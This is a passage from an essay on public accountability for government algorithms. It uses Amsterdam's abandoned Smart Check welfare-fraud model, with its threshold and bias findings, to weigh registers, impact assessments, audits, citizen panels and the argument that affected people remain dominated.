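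Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data needed investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. For a rough calculation, we can assume that half of the training cases needed investigating, only 7% of real applications do, and the two sets are otherwise alike. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 0.07/0.93 to adjust for the lower rate gives about 0.096 to 1, so a real application with that score would have roughly a 9% chance of needing investigation.

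Under the threshold formula explained earlier, an office that investigates at 9% is acting as if a missed case were about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. If the true figure were 56%, the office would be treating the needless investigation as slightly worse. The city could have published its threshold in good faith and still misled residents about its priorities.

#### Why the city stopped

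In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot, as De Zwart had recommended to the city and its council earlier that month. Groot Wassink later told council members that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that revealed such bias, and that some parties would rightly have criticised him. The council agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

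The Participation Council had asked for the same result 20 months earlier but had no power to impose consequences. By November 2023 the critics had figures showing a breach of a standard the city had set for itself, and a forum to which the alderman had to answer, both of which the council had lacked. Because the city had already chosen its measure of fairness, it could not easily switch to a more flattering one after the pilot. This is good evidence for stating a standard early, although it comes from a single city that was unusually willing to publish its failures.

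Criticism should also have reached the process the city went back to, which the city's own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by the time of the investigation. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision".

### Institutions that could give criticism force

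#### Registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the systems that government bodies use. Critics can use it to find out which systems exist, provided that the bodies fill it in. The Netherlands has one of the larger registers. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), it contained 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 eleven months earlier, and 513 organisations had joined. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined without publishing any, and Gouda had not joined.

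These numbers do not show how complete the register is, because nobody has a full list of the algorithms in use, but figures for the tax authority give a partial answer. In a 2025 document on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's site for official publications, the finance ministry reported that the authority had 84 algorithms in the register's category B. The authority had dealt with 39 of them, which had led to 35 published descriptions. The agency behind the childcare benefits affair was due to follow in 2026.

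Published entries can also be incomplete or out of date. In Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for an "impactful" face-comparison system that is still in use, the impact assessment field is empty. The entry for Smart Check, listed as *Researchworthiness*, correctly marks the model as out of use. But after an update in September 2025, the entry still included the claim that the model treated groups more equally and assessed applications better than staff. Residents could not learn from it that bias had reappeared in the pilot or why the city had stopped.

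Other countries have similar problems. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or uninformative. Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* calls the requirement "toothless in practice" because agencies face no penalty for ignoring it. In the United States, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) says the number of AI uses that federal agencies report rose by nearly 70% in a year, but it criticizes the reports for missing details and unclear risk ratings.

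A register is most useful when somebody checks it and can act on gaps. A simple rule would bar agencies from using a system until they have published a complete entry for it.

#### Impact assessments

An impact assessment requires an agency to think about harm before it uses a system. The Canadian example suggests that the choice of questions matters as much as the duty to answer them. An assessment with mostly yes-or-no answers can record that a department tests for bias without showing what it tested or found.

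Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before they first use them. They will have to describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and what harm it could do them. They will also have to say who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They will have to send the results to a supervisory authority, so a forum with legal powers will at least receive them.

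But the article does not require an agency to consult the people affected, and the authority does not have to approve the assessment before the agency goes ahead. The EU has postponed the duty to carry out the assessment to December 2027, along with the other main duties for high-risk systems, so there is no experience yet of how well it works.

#### Records of the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that agencies should keep records that let others review the entire decision process. The records would cover the reasons for commissioning the system, the choice of training data, the tests, individual decisions and their effects. The proposal draws on English administrative law, in which judges examine how an authority reached a decision as well as the decision itself.

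This wide scope is needed because problems often begin outside the model, for instance in what an agency uses it for. Cobbe and colleagues describe an "unwitting opacity" that arises when staff don't think to record something because they don't realise anyone will need it. The Dutch benefits agency's failure to keep track of who received its risk scores fits this description, and it led the ministry to give parliament false information.

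More documentation does not always help, because agencies can hide a fact by burying it in thousands of pages, a tactic the three researchers call "strategic opacity". The researchers want records suited to the people who will use them. In the benefits office's case, a court might need the file on one suspended payment, an auditor the outputs for 10,000 claims, and parliament a page on the threshold and the number of needless reviews.

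Their paper sets out a framework but does not test whether agencies with such records make fewer mistakes. Critics also cannot use records they cannot obtain, such as the bias tests that Canada did not publish.

#### Outside audits

The Amsterdam investigation shows what an outside audit can achieve. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' files, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran on its own computers before returning the totals. The tests revealed that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not examined.

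The method depends on trusting the city, which could have supplied false totals. The reporters saw no sign of this, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. An auditor with a legal right to enter the building and run the tests would not have to rely on the agency's goodwill.

Agencies seldom volunteer for such scrutiny. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French family benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Who appoints the auditor probably matters too. In Amsterdam, a firm paid by the city approved the project before the pilot, and independent reporters later found a bias that the firm had missed. One case cannot prove that payment made the difference, especially since the reporters also had the pilot's results.

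#### Panels of affected people

A panel can raise objections that engineers don't think of. In *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) argue that there is no single public whose opinion an agency could measure. Officials may care most about a risk tool's accuracy, while defendants care about how often it wrongly labels people as dangerous. The paper recommends that people with competing interests discuss such choices instead of just voting on them, even if they never agree.

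Discussion alone may not persuade people. A study of benefit recipients, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, found that even a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI. It recommends involving vulnerable groups in the design. But Amsterdam involved them and they still rejected the system, so an agency that sets up a panel has to decide in advance how it would respond to a refusal.

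Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The city's stated reason was that the council system was not working properly, and the published decision does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A year later the city created a successor under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The city executive appoints the members and must give them adequate and timely information. It must also expressly consider their advice if it arrives on time, normally within six weeks. Members of the old council may not join. The city says this is to give other people a turn.

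A duty to consider advice is better than freedom to ignore it, but the new council cannot delay or stop a project. A modest further step would be to send a panel's objection to the elected council before a pilot begins. The panel would not have a veto, but the elected council could veto the pilot.

### Does criticism leave people dominated?

A more fundamental objection is that people can remain under someone else's power even if those in charge listen to them. In *Machine learning and power relations*, Maas (2022) develops this objection from the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. The argument runs as follows:

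1. A person is dominated if they are subject to power that is both superior and unaccountable.
2. If one person needs another's action to reach a goal, the other has power over them.
3. People who need a loan or a benefit depend on those who develop and use the system that assesses them.
4. Because such systems learn and are opaque, it is often unclear whom to hold to account and on what grounds.
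5. The developers and users of the system are therefore in a position to dominate the people it assesses.

On this view, a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because he could stop being benevolent at any time. A benefits office that followed every public suggestion this year but was free to ignore them all next year would still dominate claimants. Public criticism may improve how the office behaves without ending that domination.

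Maas adds that domination comes in degrees. A loan applicant depends less on a bank if she can try another, and a refusal matters less if the money is for a luxury. By these tests, a benefits claimant is in a worse position than most bank customers, since she has nowhere else to apply and may need the money for rent.

The fourth premise is the weakest. It relies on the responsibility gap, but most of the benefits office's errors occur at a known rate, and its manager can answer for that rate. Domination also doesn't require opacity. South Africa's grant system used a simple rule, but applicants who could hardly appeal against it were still at the government's mercy. The argument is more convincing if it is based on missing remedies instead of hidden reasoning.

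Public offices already answer to courts and elected bodies. When Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check, he expected to face a council that could make trouble for him, so he was not acting as a benevolent dictator. The objection applies more strongly to the companies that supply language models. A claimant has no relationship with them, and the office may depend on them as much as she depends on the office. A company that changes its model can alter how the office treats her without having to explain the change to her or to parliament.

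Maas thinks giving everyone equal power over a system is unrealistic. Maas instead recommends outside audits, since companies cannot be relied on to check themselves, and letting the people affected contest decisions during design. Amsterdam tried the latter, and its experience suggests that being able to object does little against domination unless someone has to act on the objection.

### Disclosure as cover

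Openness may even help an agency protect a decision it has already made. Maas discusses the complaint that companies engage in "ethics washing", publishing ethical guidelines largely as marketing. A government agency could similarly hold meetings, complete an assessment and fill in a register, then answer any objection by saying that it followed every step.

De Zwart also criticized Amsterdam, which in his view used every tool that experts on responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. IJmker worried that all the protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether the city should profile applicants at all.

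One reply is that disclosure can be useful whatever its motive. After Amsterdam released its code and results, it could not control what reporters found in them. If the city had kept everything secret, its good intentions would have been even harder to question.

The objection is still right about consultations that cannot change anything. People can check for this by asking when the consultation took place and what answer would have stopped the project. Amsterdam asked the Participation Council after two years of development and overrode its refusal, but it also set conditions for the pilot and stopped when it could not show that the model met them. An agency could make its commitment to stop more credible by publishing, before a pilot, the results that would end it.

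The city would also have to ask people before it chose a tool. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, wanted the city to concentrate on the rising cost of living and the burden of documenting every change in one's circumstances. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Both suggestions would have been outside the scope of a meeting about which variables Smart Check should use.
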